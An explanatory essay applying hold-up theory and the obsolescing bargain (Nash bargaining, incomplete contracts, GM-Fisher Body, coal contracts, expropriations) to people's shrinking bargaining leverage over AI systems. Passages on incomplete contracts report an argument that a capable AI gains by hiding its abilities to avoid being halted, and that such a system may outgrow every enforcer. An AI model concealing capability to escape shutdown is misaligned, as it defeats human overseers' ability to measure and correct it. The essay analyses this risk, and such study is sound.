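# Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain as models of declining human leverage over AI

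## What leverage is and why agreements are left incomplete

Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain both describe how an agreement turns against one of its parties. In a hold-up, one party has put money into something that pays off only inside the relationship, and the other uses this to force worse terms on it. The obsolescing bargain is the economist Raymond Vernon's account of why host countries overturned the terms they had given foreign firms once they no longer needed those firms. Both models concern companies and governments, but their reasoning is also relevant to people's dealings with AI.

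AI systems and the companies that own them currently need people for labour, chips, electric power, legal permission and oversight. Because people could withhold these things, they can ask for something in return. What happens to the resulting agreements if the need ends? The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued for preserving the need, because people whom AI complements stay indispensable and so keep bargaining power at work and in politics. Mohseni (2026) doubts that this can last in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and for people that could be less than they had before AI existed.

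The other party in the bargain may be the AI systems themselves, if they act as though they have goals of their own, or the people who control them. The two sides don't have to negotiate formally. Mohseni's use of bargaining theory requires that they can want different things, that each side's conduct affects the other, and that the division of resources depends on what each would have if cooperation broke down, which need not mean war.

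### The bargaining arithmetic

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains the basic quantities in bargaining with the sale of a house. Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates £20,000 for them to divide. If they are equally patient, they will probably agree on £60,000. There may also be a small chance each day that the housing market picks up and ends the talks. If that happened, Aruna would sell to somebody else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would buy elsewhere and gain £7,000. These gains are their fallbacks, or disagreement points, meaning what each party gets if bargaining fails.

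The surplus, which Muthoo calls the net surplus, is what the parties gain by agreeing, over the sum of their fallbacks. Here it is £10,000, the £20,000 from the sale less the fallbacks of £3,000 and £7,000. An even split gives Aruna her £3,000 plus half of the £10,000, a profit of £8,000, so the price is £58,000. If her fallback had been £8,000, the surplus would have been £5,000 and an even split would have raised the price to £60,500.

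People do not always split the surplus evenly. The fraction that a party obtains is its bargaining weight. If the total to divide is $S$, party $i$ has fallback $d_i$ and weight $b_i$, and the other party $j$ has fallback $d_j$, then party $i$ receives

$$x_i = d_i + b_i\,(S - d_i - d_j).$$

The two weights add up to one. The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that the parties will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. A later version by Ehud Kalai raises each gain to the power of that party's weight, so the parties maximise $(x_i - d_i)^{b_i}(x_j - d_j)^{b_j}$. At the maximum, the two gains are in the ratio $b_i : b_j$, and since they add up to $S - d_i - d_j$, party $i$'s gain is $b_i$ times that amount.

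*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) gives the standard explanation of why real negotiators, who make offers and counter-offers, should end up anywhere near the maximum of the product in Nash's formula. It studies two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they prefer to settle sooner, and in the other because the talks may collapse. Each model has a single equilibrium, which approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. This supports the formula for rational parties who know each other's position, but it is not evidence about how people actually behave.

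A party's bargaining weight depends largely on its patience and tolerance of risk, and Muthoo shows that having more of either gets it a larger share. A union with a large strike fund can wait longer, as can a firm with a full warehouse. Muthoo's example is Margaret Thatcher's government getting the Coal Board to stock a year's worth of coal before it faced the miners' union. Many economists call this weight "bargaining power", which is easily confused with leverage. Leverage is a party's ability to obtain good terms. It increases with how much the party would keep, and how much the other side would lose, if they reached no agreement, so a patient negotiator with a terrible fallback can still do badly.

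### Two ways to lose leverage

Under the formula, a party's terms can worsen because its own fallback has dropped, as in hold-up, or because the other side's fallback has risen, as in the obsolescing bargain.

Suppose a group of engineers keeps a data centre running for its owner, and the two sides together produce 100 a year. The engineers could earn 20 elsewhere, and the owner could get 20 out of the site without them. That leaves a surplus of 60, which they split equally because their bargaining weights are equal, so each side receives 50. The engineers then move to the remote town where the site stands and spend years learning equipment that nobody else uses. No other employer would now pay them anything, so their fallback drops from 20 to zero. Suppose instead that the engineers stay employable, but the owner buys software that can run the site without them and produce 60 a year.

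| Situation | Engineers' fallback | Owner's fallback | Surplus | Engineers receive | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When they sign | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Hold-up | 0 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Obsolescing bargain | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Both at once | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

In the hold-up, the surplus the two sides gain by working together grows from 60 to 80 while the engineers' pay falls. Both parties can therefore have a lot to lose from a breakup without the weaker one being safe. In the obsolescing bargain, the engineers are as skilled and employable as on the day they signed, but they lose 20 a year because of a change on the owner's side.

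A party with bargaining weight $b_i$ loses $1 - b_i$ for each unit taken from its own fallback and $b_i$ for each unit added to the other side's, so the two changes are equally bad when the weights are equal. A party with a weight of one tenth loses 0.9 in the first case and only 0.1 in the second, because it gets hardly any of the surplus and depends on what it can keep by itself. Mohseni assumes that the AI side's bargaining weight will increase with capability. If that is right, people's terms will depend more and more on what they could keep without an agreement.

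Mohseni identifies two sources of human leverage over AI: the AI's dependence on what people supply and the costs people can impose on it if bargaining fails. Both lower the AI side's fallback, meaning what it would have after a breakdown, so losing either fits the obsolescing bargain model. Sunk investments can weaken people's own fallback, but so can an AI that outbids them for land, energy and materials, even if they have invested nothing in the relationship. Nash recognised in 1953 that a fallback depends on what the parties can do to each other as well as what each would have alone.

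An alternative that a party can take only by choosing to leave the talks sets a floor under its share and otherwise has no effect. Economists call this the outside option principle. In Muthoo's example, another buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer before she talks to Mohan, who would have paid £60,000 without it. An offer of £59,000 does not help her, because Mohan knows that she will not give up £60,000 to collect £59,000. If the offer is £62,000, he has to match it but need not pay more. The formula fits better when the talks may collapse by accident, or when the fallback is what a party receives while the disagreement lasts, as when Aruna goes on living in her house.

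The two readings differ in how much warning the weaker side gets. Under the formula, the engineers' pay falls with every improvement in the owner's software. Under the outside option principle, their pay stays the same while the software can do less than half the work, because the owner is already getting 50. Beyond that point, any further gain in what the software can produce comes straight out of the engineers' pay. In that case, people who watched only their current terms would not see their leverage declining until the decline was well under way.

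### Sunk costs and renegotiation

Suppose the engineers spent 15 on moving and training. The table leaves this out because it is a sunk cost. The money is gone whether or not the parties agree, so it has no bearing on how they divide the 100. The engineers' position is weaker because they made a relationship-specific investment, which is spending that is worth much more inside one relationship than anywhere else. If they had spent the 15 on skills that every employer wants, the cost would still have been sunk, but their fallback would have stayed at 20 or gone up.

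If a court would enforce a wage of 50 in all circumstances, the engineers would get 50 when talks fail, and the changes in the table would not affect them. Both models therefore need some way for renegotiation to happen, that is, for new terms to replace agreed ones after circumstances or fallbacks have changed. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), gives the example of a loan. A manager borrows 100 dollars for a project that will yield 120, and promises to repay the 100 at the end. Halfway through, she threatens to quit unless the lender reduces the debt. The project is worth nothing without her, so both fallbacks in the formula are zero, and with equal weights the lender ends up with 60. If the lender could seize assets worth 40 at that stage, the formula would give him 40 plus half of the remaining 80, or 80. A lender without such security would foresee the threat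 and not lend, which is the problem of underinvestment.

The manager and her lender had agreed on a definite sum, but its payment depended on her work, and the lender could not make her keep working.

### Why contracts are incomplete

An incomplete contract is an agreement that does not settle what happens in every circumstance, or whose terms cannot all be enforced. Hart's main illustration is a power plant that its owner builds next to a coal mine. The owners of the plant and the mine sign a long-term contract for coal. The plant's owner wants pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities and nobody can say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the mine's owner may be within his rights to supply it because the contract does not mention ash. He can then charge a high price for switching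 to cleaner coal, since bringing coal from another mine would cost the plant too much. If the two cannot agree on a price, the plant's fallback is to burn the high-ash coal.

Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) lists the reasons economists usually give for such gaps. The parties may not foresee an event, or they may foresee so many that describing them all would cost too much. A court may also be unable to confirm what happened, even when the parties themselves have no doubt. Economists call a fact observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if they can prove it to an outsider. If the mine's owner and the plant's owner both know what a tonne costs to dig but no judge could establish it, a clause that depends on that cost is worth little. Vagueness is common in public life as well. Tirole notes that the US State Department's mandate is to promote the country's long-range security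 and well-being, and does not specify what it should do in each case.

Tirole does not think these reasons suffice. He and Eric Maskin argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the cost of foreseeing or describing events need not restrict a contract at all if the parties can attach probabilities to their future payoffs. Models of hold-up already assume that they can, since a party that fears hold-up must have some idea of what it stands to lose.

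Hart describes one device of the kind they had in mind. Suppose the plant's owner pays the mine manager more when her costs are higher, which gives her a motive to exaggerate. Her true cost is 40 a tonne and she reports 60. The owner may challenge the report and name 40 instead. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and has to decide whether to supply coal at 50, halfway between the two figures. If her true cost is 40, she gains by selling, which shows that she lied, and the owner collects the fine. If her true cost were 60, she would refuse to sell at 50, and the owner would pay a fine for a false challenge. Knowing this, the manager reports honestly and nobody challenges her, so the contract can depend on her cost even though no court could verify it.

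Renegotiation can undo such devices. In Tirole's example, a researcher may come up with an innovation worth $V$ to a client, but neither can describe it beforehand. They agree that the researcher will present a technique and that the client will either accept it and pay a set fraction of $V$, or refuse it and pay nothing, with no further dealings. The client will accept a real innovation and refuse a useless one, so the inability to describe it does no harm. But if the two can deal again after a refusal, the client can refuse a valuable innovation, pretend it is worthless, and then negotiate a price of $V/2$. Tirole proves that under these conditions no contract gets the researcher more than $V/2$.

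Businesses leave gaps in their contracts, but theorists disagree about why. In reply to Maskin and Tirole, Hart and Moore built a model in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that gives incompleteness a rigorous basis. Hart says it requires both parties to be risk-neutral, unable to bring in a third party, and always able to renegotiate, and he finds these assumptions uncomfortably strong. He puts more weight on the fact that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published, he knew of nobody who had used their mechanisms, and he concludes that people are not fully rational.

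For agreements with the AI side, the assumptions about outsiders and renegotiation matter most. Maskin and Tirole's device needs somebody who can collect the fine and hold both parties to the result, as a working court can for two companies. A party that may outgrow every enforcer raises the commitment problem, because it cannot make a believable promise about what it will do once it is stronger. Verification is also difficult. A government could tie an AI developer's obligations to its systems' independence, the fraction of their full output that they could produce without human cooperation, but a court would have to be able to measure it. Mohseni shows that if people would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI can gain by hiding its ability, whatever its attitude to people. The systems' independence might then not even be observable, and Maskin and Tirole's device cannot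 fix that, because it works only when the other party knows the truth and can challenge a lie.

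## The hold-up problem: how a sunk investment gives away leverage

The engineers in the data-centre example lost pay because they had trained on equipment that nobody else uses. Much of the economics of hold-up concerns the earlier decision whether to make such an investment. A party that expects to lose leverage by investing may hold back, and then both sides lose what the investment would have produced.

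### Why a worthwhile investment does not happen

Suppose a seller has a unit of a component that only one buyer can use, and the buyer has no other supplier. The unit is worth 10 to the buyer as it stands. The seller could spend 8 to adapt it to the buyer's machinery, which would raise its value to 22. That adds 12 in value, for a joint gain of 4 after the cost of adapting it.

The seller has to pay for the work before agreeing on a price with the buyer, because neither can describe the work in advance in terms a court could check. Once the seller has spent the 8, it is a sunk cost and has no effect on the bargaining. Without a deal both get nothing, since the seller cannot sell the unit to anybody else and the buyer cannot get one elsewhere. With equal bargaining weights, the seller receives 11, half of the 22. Without the adaptation, it would have received 5, half of the 10. Adapting therefore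 raises the seller's revenue by 6 and costs it 8, so a seller who foresees this does not adapt.

| | Seller leaves the unit alone | Seller adapts the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 10 | 22 |
| Price | 5 | 11 |
| Seller's gain after costs | 5 | 3 |
| Buyer's gain | 5 | 11 |
| Total gain | 10 | 14 |

The buyer would gladly promise a better price, because it gains 6 if the seller adapts. Any price between 13 and 17 for the adapted unit would leave both parties better off than with the original one. But after the seller spends its 8, the buyer can go back on a promise of 15 and bargain the price down to 11, and the seller will accept because it has no other use for the unit.

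Paying part of the cost in advance does not help either. If the buyer pays 4 upfront, a seller who adapts the unit ends up with 11 + 4 − 8 = 7, while one who keeps the money without adapting it ends up with 5 + 4 = 9. The payment works only if the buyer can prove what the seller did with it.

With a bargaining weight of $b$, the seller receives $10b$ for the original unit and $22b$ for the adapted one. Adapting brings in an extra $12b$, which covers the cost of 8 only if $b$ is at least two thirds, twice the buyer's weight. Because the seller pays the whole cost of the investment but collects only the share $b$ of the return, only a seller with all the bargaining weight would make every worthwhile investment.

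The seller's own fallback can make up for a low weight. If the investment raises the total value by $\Delta V$ and the seller's fallback by $\Delta d$, and does not change the buyer's fallback, the bargaining formula gives the seller an extra

$$b\,\Delta V + (1-b)\,\Delta d.$$

In the example, $\Delta V$ is 12 and $\Delta d$ is zero, because the adaptation is worthless outside the relationship. If the seller could get 4 for the adapted unit elsewhere, and still nothing for the original, its extra revenue would be 6 + 2 = 8 and it would break even. (Under the outside option principle an offer of 4 would make no difference, since the seller already gets 11. The offer would have to reach 13.)

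If instead the buyer's fallback improved, so that the buyer could get 4 without the seller, the price would drop to 3 for the original unit and 9 for the adapted one. The seller would earn less in both cases, but adapting would still bring in an extra 6. An improvement in the other side's position can therefore reduce a party's income substantially without changing its incentive to invest.

### From printing presses to ownership

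Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate hold-up with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who pays $5,500 a day in rent. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and push the rent down almost to $3,500, and the owner will do better to accept than to switch customers. If there were no second publisher, the owner's best alternative would be to move the press, which would then earn only $1,000 a day after running costs. The amount the first publisher could extract would rise from $2,000 to $3,000 a day.

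This does not require a monopoly. Many press owners may have competed for the job, and the publisher gains power over the winner only once the press is in place. Oliver Williamson made this change central to *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He called it the "fundamental transformation", in which a market with many bidders becomes a relationship between two parties who cannot easily replace each other. He distinguished several ways of becoming tied to a partner, including building next to it, buying equipment designed for it, learning skills only it needs, and adding capacity only its orders can fill. The engineers who moved to the remote data centre and learned its equipment had tied themselves by both place and skill.

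The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper loses a lot of money when it misses an edition, so the press owner can threaten to pull out, or invent breakdowns, to get a higher rent. Klein and colleagues point out that the threat is credible even though it is illegal, because even a short delay hurts the publisher more than a later court victory would help it. An enforceable contract may therefore fail to prevent hold-up. They argue that this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry and can print anywhere in the country, generally do not. Firms that fear hold-up and do not merge have to protect themselves in costlier ways, such as keeping standby equipment, holding larger stocks and making fewer specialised investments.

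In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) questioned whether merging fully solves the hold-up problem. When a firm buys its supplier, the supplier's former owner becomes an employee who is just as self-interested as before. If mergers always reduced opportunism, a single enormous firm could do everything at least as well as many separate ones.

Their answer depends on the rights that come with ownership. A contract gives each party specific rights, and the owner of an asset holds all other rights over it. Suppose a publisher has a contract with a printer for a fixed number of copies, and the book sells better than they expected. The contract does not mention another print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether there will be one. In Hart's example of the power plant and the coal mine, if the plant's owner also owned the mine, it could order the miners to dig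 where the coal has less ash. If the mine's owner also owned the plant, it could have the boiler altered to burn the high-ash coal.

In this model, the two sides still negotiate and reach the efficient decision. Ownership changes what each would have if they failed to agree, and so changes how much each ends up with. Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides split the gains from agreeing equally, whoever owns the assets. Buying an asset therefore increases a party's leverage only by improving its fallback.

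The seller in the earlier example would adapt the unit if it owned the buyer's plant. Suppose it could then use the component without the buyer, but only half as well, and so produce 5 from the original unit or 11 from the adapted one. Adapting would raise the seller's fallback by 6, and the formula would give it an extra 6 + 3 = 9, which is more than the cost of 8.

The change gives the buyer less reason to improve the plant, because the seller could now keep part of any improvement without him. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the party whose investment depends on it most, and that separate ownership is best when each party's results depend mainly on decisions about its own assets.

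Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extend the argument to employees who own nothing. They reduce ownership to a single right, the right to exclude other people from using the asset. Their example is a yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who is the only customer. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split gives him 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper, and the chef gets half of the 240, which is more than he spent.

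It would be efficient for the tycoon to own the yacht in this example even though he invests nothing. If the skipper could also add 240 in value at a cost of 100, only the tycoon's ownership would lead both workers to invest, because each would have to share his return with one person instead of two. Hart and Moore also conclude that workers who need an asset will partly serve the interests of whoever can shut them out of it, although nobody owns the workers.

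The contract theorist Bengt Holmström objected in *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (1999) that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Ownership is also only as secure as its enforcement. Grossman and Hart define it as the rights that the owner has not signed away and nobody has taken by force, and governments have sometimes taken foreign firms' assets by force.

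### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up is General Motors' relationship with Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. According to Klein and colleagues, car makers were moving in 1919 from open, largely wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required specialised stamping machines. General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher, so that Fisher could invest in the machines without worrying that General Motors would switch to another supplier.

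That clause protected Fisher but left General Motors exposed, since it could no longer buy from a rival if Fisher raised its prices. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, with interest on capital excluded from cost. Fisher could not charge General Motors more than it charged other car makers for similar bodies, or more than the average market price, and disputes over price went to compulsory arbitration.

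Demand for closed bodies then grew far more than either side had expected, and by 1924 more than 65 per cent of General Motors' cars had them. Fisher was making many more bodies with each dollar of capital, so the 17.6 per cent margin, which had to cover the cost of capital, became very generous, and General Motors thought it was paying too much. General Motors also wanted Fisher to build body plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. Klein and colleagues say that Fisher refused, perhaps because such plants would have put its investment at risk. General Motors began negotiating to buy the rest of Fisher in 1924 and completed the merger in 1926.

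Much of the support for this account comes from testimony that Alfred Sloan, who had run General Motors, gave in an antitrust case in 1952 and 1953. The US government wanted to show that General Motors had bought Fisher to steer its glass orders to DuPont, so Sloan had a reason to offer another motive. He was also recalling events from almost thirty years earlier.

In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), Ronald Coase denied that any hold-up had taken place. He argued that Fisher did build plants close to those of General Motors, and that General Motors bought the company to bring the Fisher brothers fully into its management. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, had described the hold-up theory as an extension of Coase's 1937 article *The Nature of the Firm*, which started economists asking why firms make some things themselves and buy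 others.

The 1919 terms give his reading some support. General Motors bought 60 per cent of Fisher's shares when it signed the contract, but the brothers kept half the voting rights for five years. The four younger brothers were guaranteed jobs for the same period, and the two elder ones could leave when it ended. These arrangements were due to end in 1924, so General Motors had a reason to open talks that year even if Fisher was behaving well. Klein and colleagues knew about the 60 per cent stake but believed the brothers had kept complete control of their company.

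Klein replied the same year with *Fisher-General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*. He maintained that a hold-up had occurred, and emphasised Fisher's reluctance to invest in a body plant at Flint, where General Motors made its Buicks. In *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (1996), he had explained how this could happen between parties who had dealt with each other in good faith. An imperfect contract holds as long as each side would lose more in future business by exploiting its gaps than it would gain, but a large enough change in the market can make exploiting them worthwhile. In his account, the surge in demand for closed bodies did this to the Fisher contract.

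In 2008, Klein was still arguing with the legal scholar Victor Goldberg over whether the original contract was enforceable. If Coase is right, the theory has lost its best-known example, but other firms may still merge because they fear hold-up. One merger with several plausible motives could not establish the theory anyway.

### Coal contracts

Coal gives a better test, because many power plants buy it under written contracts and some depend much more than others on a particular mine. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities in the United States. He recorded the length of each contract agreed at signing. He also estimated how far the parties' investments tied them to each other, using indicators such as whether the plant was next to the mine, which region the coal came from and how much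 coal the contract covered each year.

The contracts were longer where these investments mattered more. Joskow took this as strong support for the view that parties who expect to depend on each other settle the terms in advance to avoid repeated bargaining later. The finding is about how firms guard against hold-up, and it does not show how often hold-up happens or how much investment the fear of it prevents.

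Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) mostly agreed with him in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, a later study of 89 Wyoming contracts signed between 1972 and 1984. Contracts were longer where mines had made specific investments in their reserves and where utilities had built generating units for the local coal. But contracts were shorter where one side had dedicated capacity to the other, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

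Long contracts could also be the cause of specialised investment rather than its result, since a utility that already has a thirty-year contract can safely build a boiler for one mine's coal. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by studying a change that came from outside the relationship, the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990. He used a feature of the law's design to compare affected utilities with others, before and after it passed. Where the law made utilities' investments less specific to their suppliers, contracts became shorter and moved towards fixed prices. This is better evidence than Joskow's that dependence itself causes firms to sign longer contracts.

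### What the model leaves out

In Grossman and Hart's model, renegotiation costs nothing and both sides know all the relevant facts, so talks never collapse or halt production, and all the waste is in the investment. The seller and the buyer in the example trade at a price of 5 with no visible conflict or broken promise, but they miss a gain of 4 from an adaptation that never took place. A lack of visible disputes is therefore no evidence that hold-up is harmless. The theory is also hard to test, since a researcher would have to measure investments that nobody made.

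In the model, a seller with enough bargaining weight or a good enough fallback will still make specialised investments without special protection, so underinvestment is not inevitable. Some theorists have designed option contracts that would restore the motive to invest, and laboratory experiments suggest that people do not always behave as the model predicts.

It also assumes that the investor sees the hold-up coming. Suppose that the seller believes the buyer's promise to pay 15 for the adapted unit. The seller spends 8, receives 11 and is left with 3, when it expected 7 and could have had 5 by doing nothing. The two parties together have 14, compared with the 10 they would have had if the seller had been suspicious. Foresight therefore loses both sides some of the possible gain, but it keeps the investor from ending up worse off than if it had never invested. People who rebuild their work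 around an AI service, expecting its terms to stay the same, would be in the trusting seller's position.

Klein and colleagues call a breach "opportunistic" only if the other party did not anticipate it. If both sides correctly estimate the temptation to cheat, they either pay enough to remove it or do not make the deal, so opportunism occurs only when one of them underestimates it. According to Klein, General Motors made that mistake in 1919, when it agreed to buy its closed car bodies from one supplier for ten years without knowing how many it would need.

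## The obsolescing bargain between host countries and foreign firms

A company that builds a mine abroad ties itself to one place, as the press owner did, but its partner is a government that can change the law. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon argued that the company tends to get generous terms at first, because the country has ore but lacks the money and skills to extract it. Later, the government tends to ask for more. It may raise taxes, demand part ownership or take the mine from the company (expropriation). In *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), Eden writes that Vernon thought such conflicts were inevitable, because a company answers to its shareholders and operates worldwide, while a government answers to its citizens and controls one territory.

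Economists had already considered how a country and a foreign firm would divide their gains. Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that the firm should receive just enough profit to make it invest. Charles Kindleberger pointed out in 1965 that this is only the lower limit on the firm's profit, and that the upper limit is what its services are worth to the country. In *Foreign Direct Investment in Competing Host Countries*, Andersson (1989) credits Vernon and Theodore Moran, who studied copper mining in Chile, with adding time and risk. In their account, the country's share grows over time.

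### Why the terms change

In Vernon's account, the firm's spending becomes a sunk cost, the country learns to do the firm's work, and a successful project makes the original terms look too generous.

A mining company can choose among competing countries before it invests, but it cannot move the mine afterwards. Andersson adds that the company pays at the start and earns its return later, while the country benefits early and then sees the profits go abroad. The company therefore becomes easier to pressure just as the country begins to feel the cost of the arrangement.

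Learning strengthens the country's bargaining position. Local staff learn to manage the mine, local competitors pick up the technology, and as the economy develops the country gains its own access to foreign buyers and equipment. The country could then replace the firm more cheaply.

The firm invested without knowing whether it would find ore. If the ore turns out to be rich, people in the country see large profits leaving and no longer give the firm much credit for the risk it took.

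A firm's fallback worsens once it has sunk money into a project, and the host country's improves as it learns the business. The project's success may change neither fallback and still leave the agreed terms far from what the two sides would agree on today. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, treat the obsolescing bargain as the same thing as the hold-up problem, and give as an example the attempt to renegotiate Enron's contract for the Dabhol power station in India. The hold-up problem accounts for the sunk cost but not for the country's learning, which can by itself decide whether a mine is worth building. People could be on either side of such a bargain with AI, since they pay for AI systems and also control things the systems need.

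### The example of a mine

Suppose a mine costs the firm 100 to build and yields 60 a year for five years, a net gain of 300 − 100 = 200. If the firm and the host country had equal bargaining weights, would each gain nothing without a deal, and could fix the terms permanently before construction, each would gain 100. The firm would receive 200 of the 300, or 40 a year.

Once the mine exists, the 100 the firm spent on it no longer affects the bargaining. If the country cannot run the mine and the firm cannot run it without the government's permission, both fallbacks are zero and they split each year's 60 equally. The firm receives 30 a year, for a total of 150. This is 50 less than it would receive if the bargain took its cost into account, but it still makes a profit of 50, so it invests.

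Now suppose the country could produce 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the output alone in successive years, and the two sides renegotiate every year.

| Year | Country's fallback | Surplus | Firm receives | Country receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 36 | 18 | 42 |
| 4 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 48 |
| 5 | 48 | 12 | 6 | 54 |
| Total | | | 90 | 210 |

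The firm would receive 90 for a mine that costs 100, so it does not build one. The country gets nothing, though it would have received 150 if it had been unable to learn. Promising to leave the firm 30 a year would not help unless the country had some reason to keep that promise.

Whether the firm invests depends on how fast the country learns. If the country's ability rises by a fraction $g$ of the full output each year, starting from zero, the firm receives $150 - 300g$ over the five years. It therefore invests if $g$ is at most one sixth, or about 17 percentage points a year. A firm with a higher bargaining weight would invest even if the country learned faster. At the speed in the table, the firm needs a weight of five ninths to break even, compared with one third if the country learned nothing.

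The country could also pay part of the construction cost. Any contribution above 10 would make the mine worthwhile for the firm, and the country would still gain almost 200. Unlike the buyer of the adapted component, a government can see whether the work is being done and pay as it proceeds. But a country that needs a foreign firm's money may not have any to contribute.

The table applies to a country that could operate the mine during a dispute. If the country can use its skills only by expelling the firm permanently, the outside option principle applies, and being able to produce 12 or 24 alone does not improve its terms when it already receives 30. The firm then gets 30 in each of the first three years, 24 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth, for a total of 126, and it builds the mine. The country's learning can therefore prevent the investment or only reduce the firm's profits, depending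 on whether the country could use its skills during a dispute.

Risk can stop the investment even if the country never learns. Suppose only half of such projects find ore, and the firm loses its 100 on the others. The expected revenue is 150 and the expected gain is 50. The two sides would split that gain equally by letting the firm keep 50 a year from a successful mine and giving the country 10. Once there is a mine, the government sees that the firm will collect 250 on an outlay of 100. It can insist on an equal split of the revenue, which cuts the firm's receipts to 150. A firm that foresaw this would expect to receive only 75 on average, less than its outlay, and would not look for ore.

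The country never seizes the mine in this example. In the fifth year it could produce 48 alone, but it gets 54 by letting the firm stay, and the firm prefers 6 to nothing. If both sides know these figures, the threat of seizure is enough to change the terms. Andersson notes that a takeover pays only if the profit under local ownership is greater than the tax the government could collect from the foreign owner's profit. This may happen if the firm hides its profit, for example by selling the ore too cheaply to its parent company. Counts of seizures therefore include mainly the bargains that broke down and leave out the firms that accepted worse terms and stayed.

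### Copper in Chile and oil in Canada

Chile nationalised the mines of two American copper companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, by Eden, Lenway and Schuler, summarises Moran's study of the industry, which compares the two. Kennecott's alliances inside Chile and abroad helped it get nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no such allies in Chile and received nothing. Moran concluded that companies in extractive industries can protect themselves by putting less of their own money at risk and by giving the government more to lose if it breaks its word.

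In the mine example, suppose that a seizure in the fifth year would cost the country 30 because foreign lenders and customers would retaliate. The country's fallback would drop from 48 to 18, and the firm would receive 21 instead of 6. The firm would recover much of its leverage without any change in either side's ability to mine.

Two companies are a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways that affected how Chile treated them. The contrast also dates from Salvador Allende's government, and the military regime that overthrew him in 1973 later reached settlements with both companies.

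Canada's National Energy Program was meant to give Canadians more control of the oil industry. Barbara Jenkins found in 1986 that foreign oil companies had defeated it by getting the US government to support them, moving drilling rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments. Canada already had the wells that the companies had drilled, but the companies still had leverage because Canada wanted them to invest in new ones.

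### The wave of seizures

Stephen Kobrin, a professor of management, recorded seizures of foreign firms in developing countries, and Michael Minor extended the record to 1985. They counted "acts", each covering all the firms that one country seized in one industry in one year. Forced sales and renegotiated contracts counted if they transferred ownership. The data Andersson used contain 574 acts between 1960 and 1985, affecting about 1,550 firms. Governments carried out 72.1 per cent of the acts between 1968 and 1976. The annual number reached 83 in 1975, then fell to about 16 a year from 1977 to 1979.

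Most seizures before the late 1960s were part of political upheavals, as in Cuba in 1959, when governments took over foreign property wholesale. Other governments held back because they feared retaliation by the investors' home countries. From the late 1960s, governments of all ideologies began to seize selected firms, often while encouraging others to invest. Bargaining explains this behaviour more easily than hostility to foreign business does.

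Governments' choice of targets supports the idea that learning matters. Kobrin found that they were especially likely to take firms with mature, easily copied technology and local managers. Natural resources accounted for 31 per cent of the acts between 1960 and 1979 and manufacturing for 27 per cent, but there were many more factories than mines. Relative to the number of firms, natural resources, infrastructure and banking were the most vulnerable. About three quarters of the acts targeted wholly foreign-owned firms.

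Learning is gradual, however, and does not explain why so many governments acted within the same few years. David Jodice (1980) studied fifty developing countries between 1968 and 1976 and used national conditions to explain about 60 per cent of the variation in how much foreign investment in natural resources they expropriated. The most important factor was instability in export earnings, followed by the share of national income that the government collected, which he used as a measure of its administrative capacity. Governments that were short of money and able to run what they took were thus more likely to seize foreign firms.

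Jodice also reported that political violence made seizures more likely. Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, could not reproduce this result from the published data. In his best attempt, changes in internal violence explained 6.5 per cent of the variation, and in his other attempts they explained no more than 2 per cent. Violence had declined from the previous decade in 35 of the 50 countries. Minor suggests that economic trouble causes both instability and expropriation, which would make them occur together even if neither causes the other.

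*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high and political institutions were weak. A higher price makes an oil field more valuable but does not improve the government's ability to run it, so the price finding supports the part of Vernon's account that concerns success. It also suggests why seizures come in waves, since the price of oil rises for every producer at the same time.

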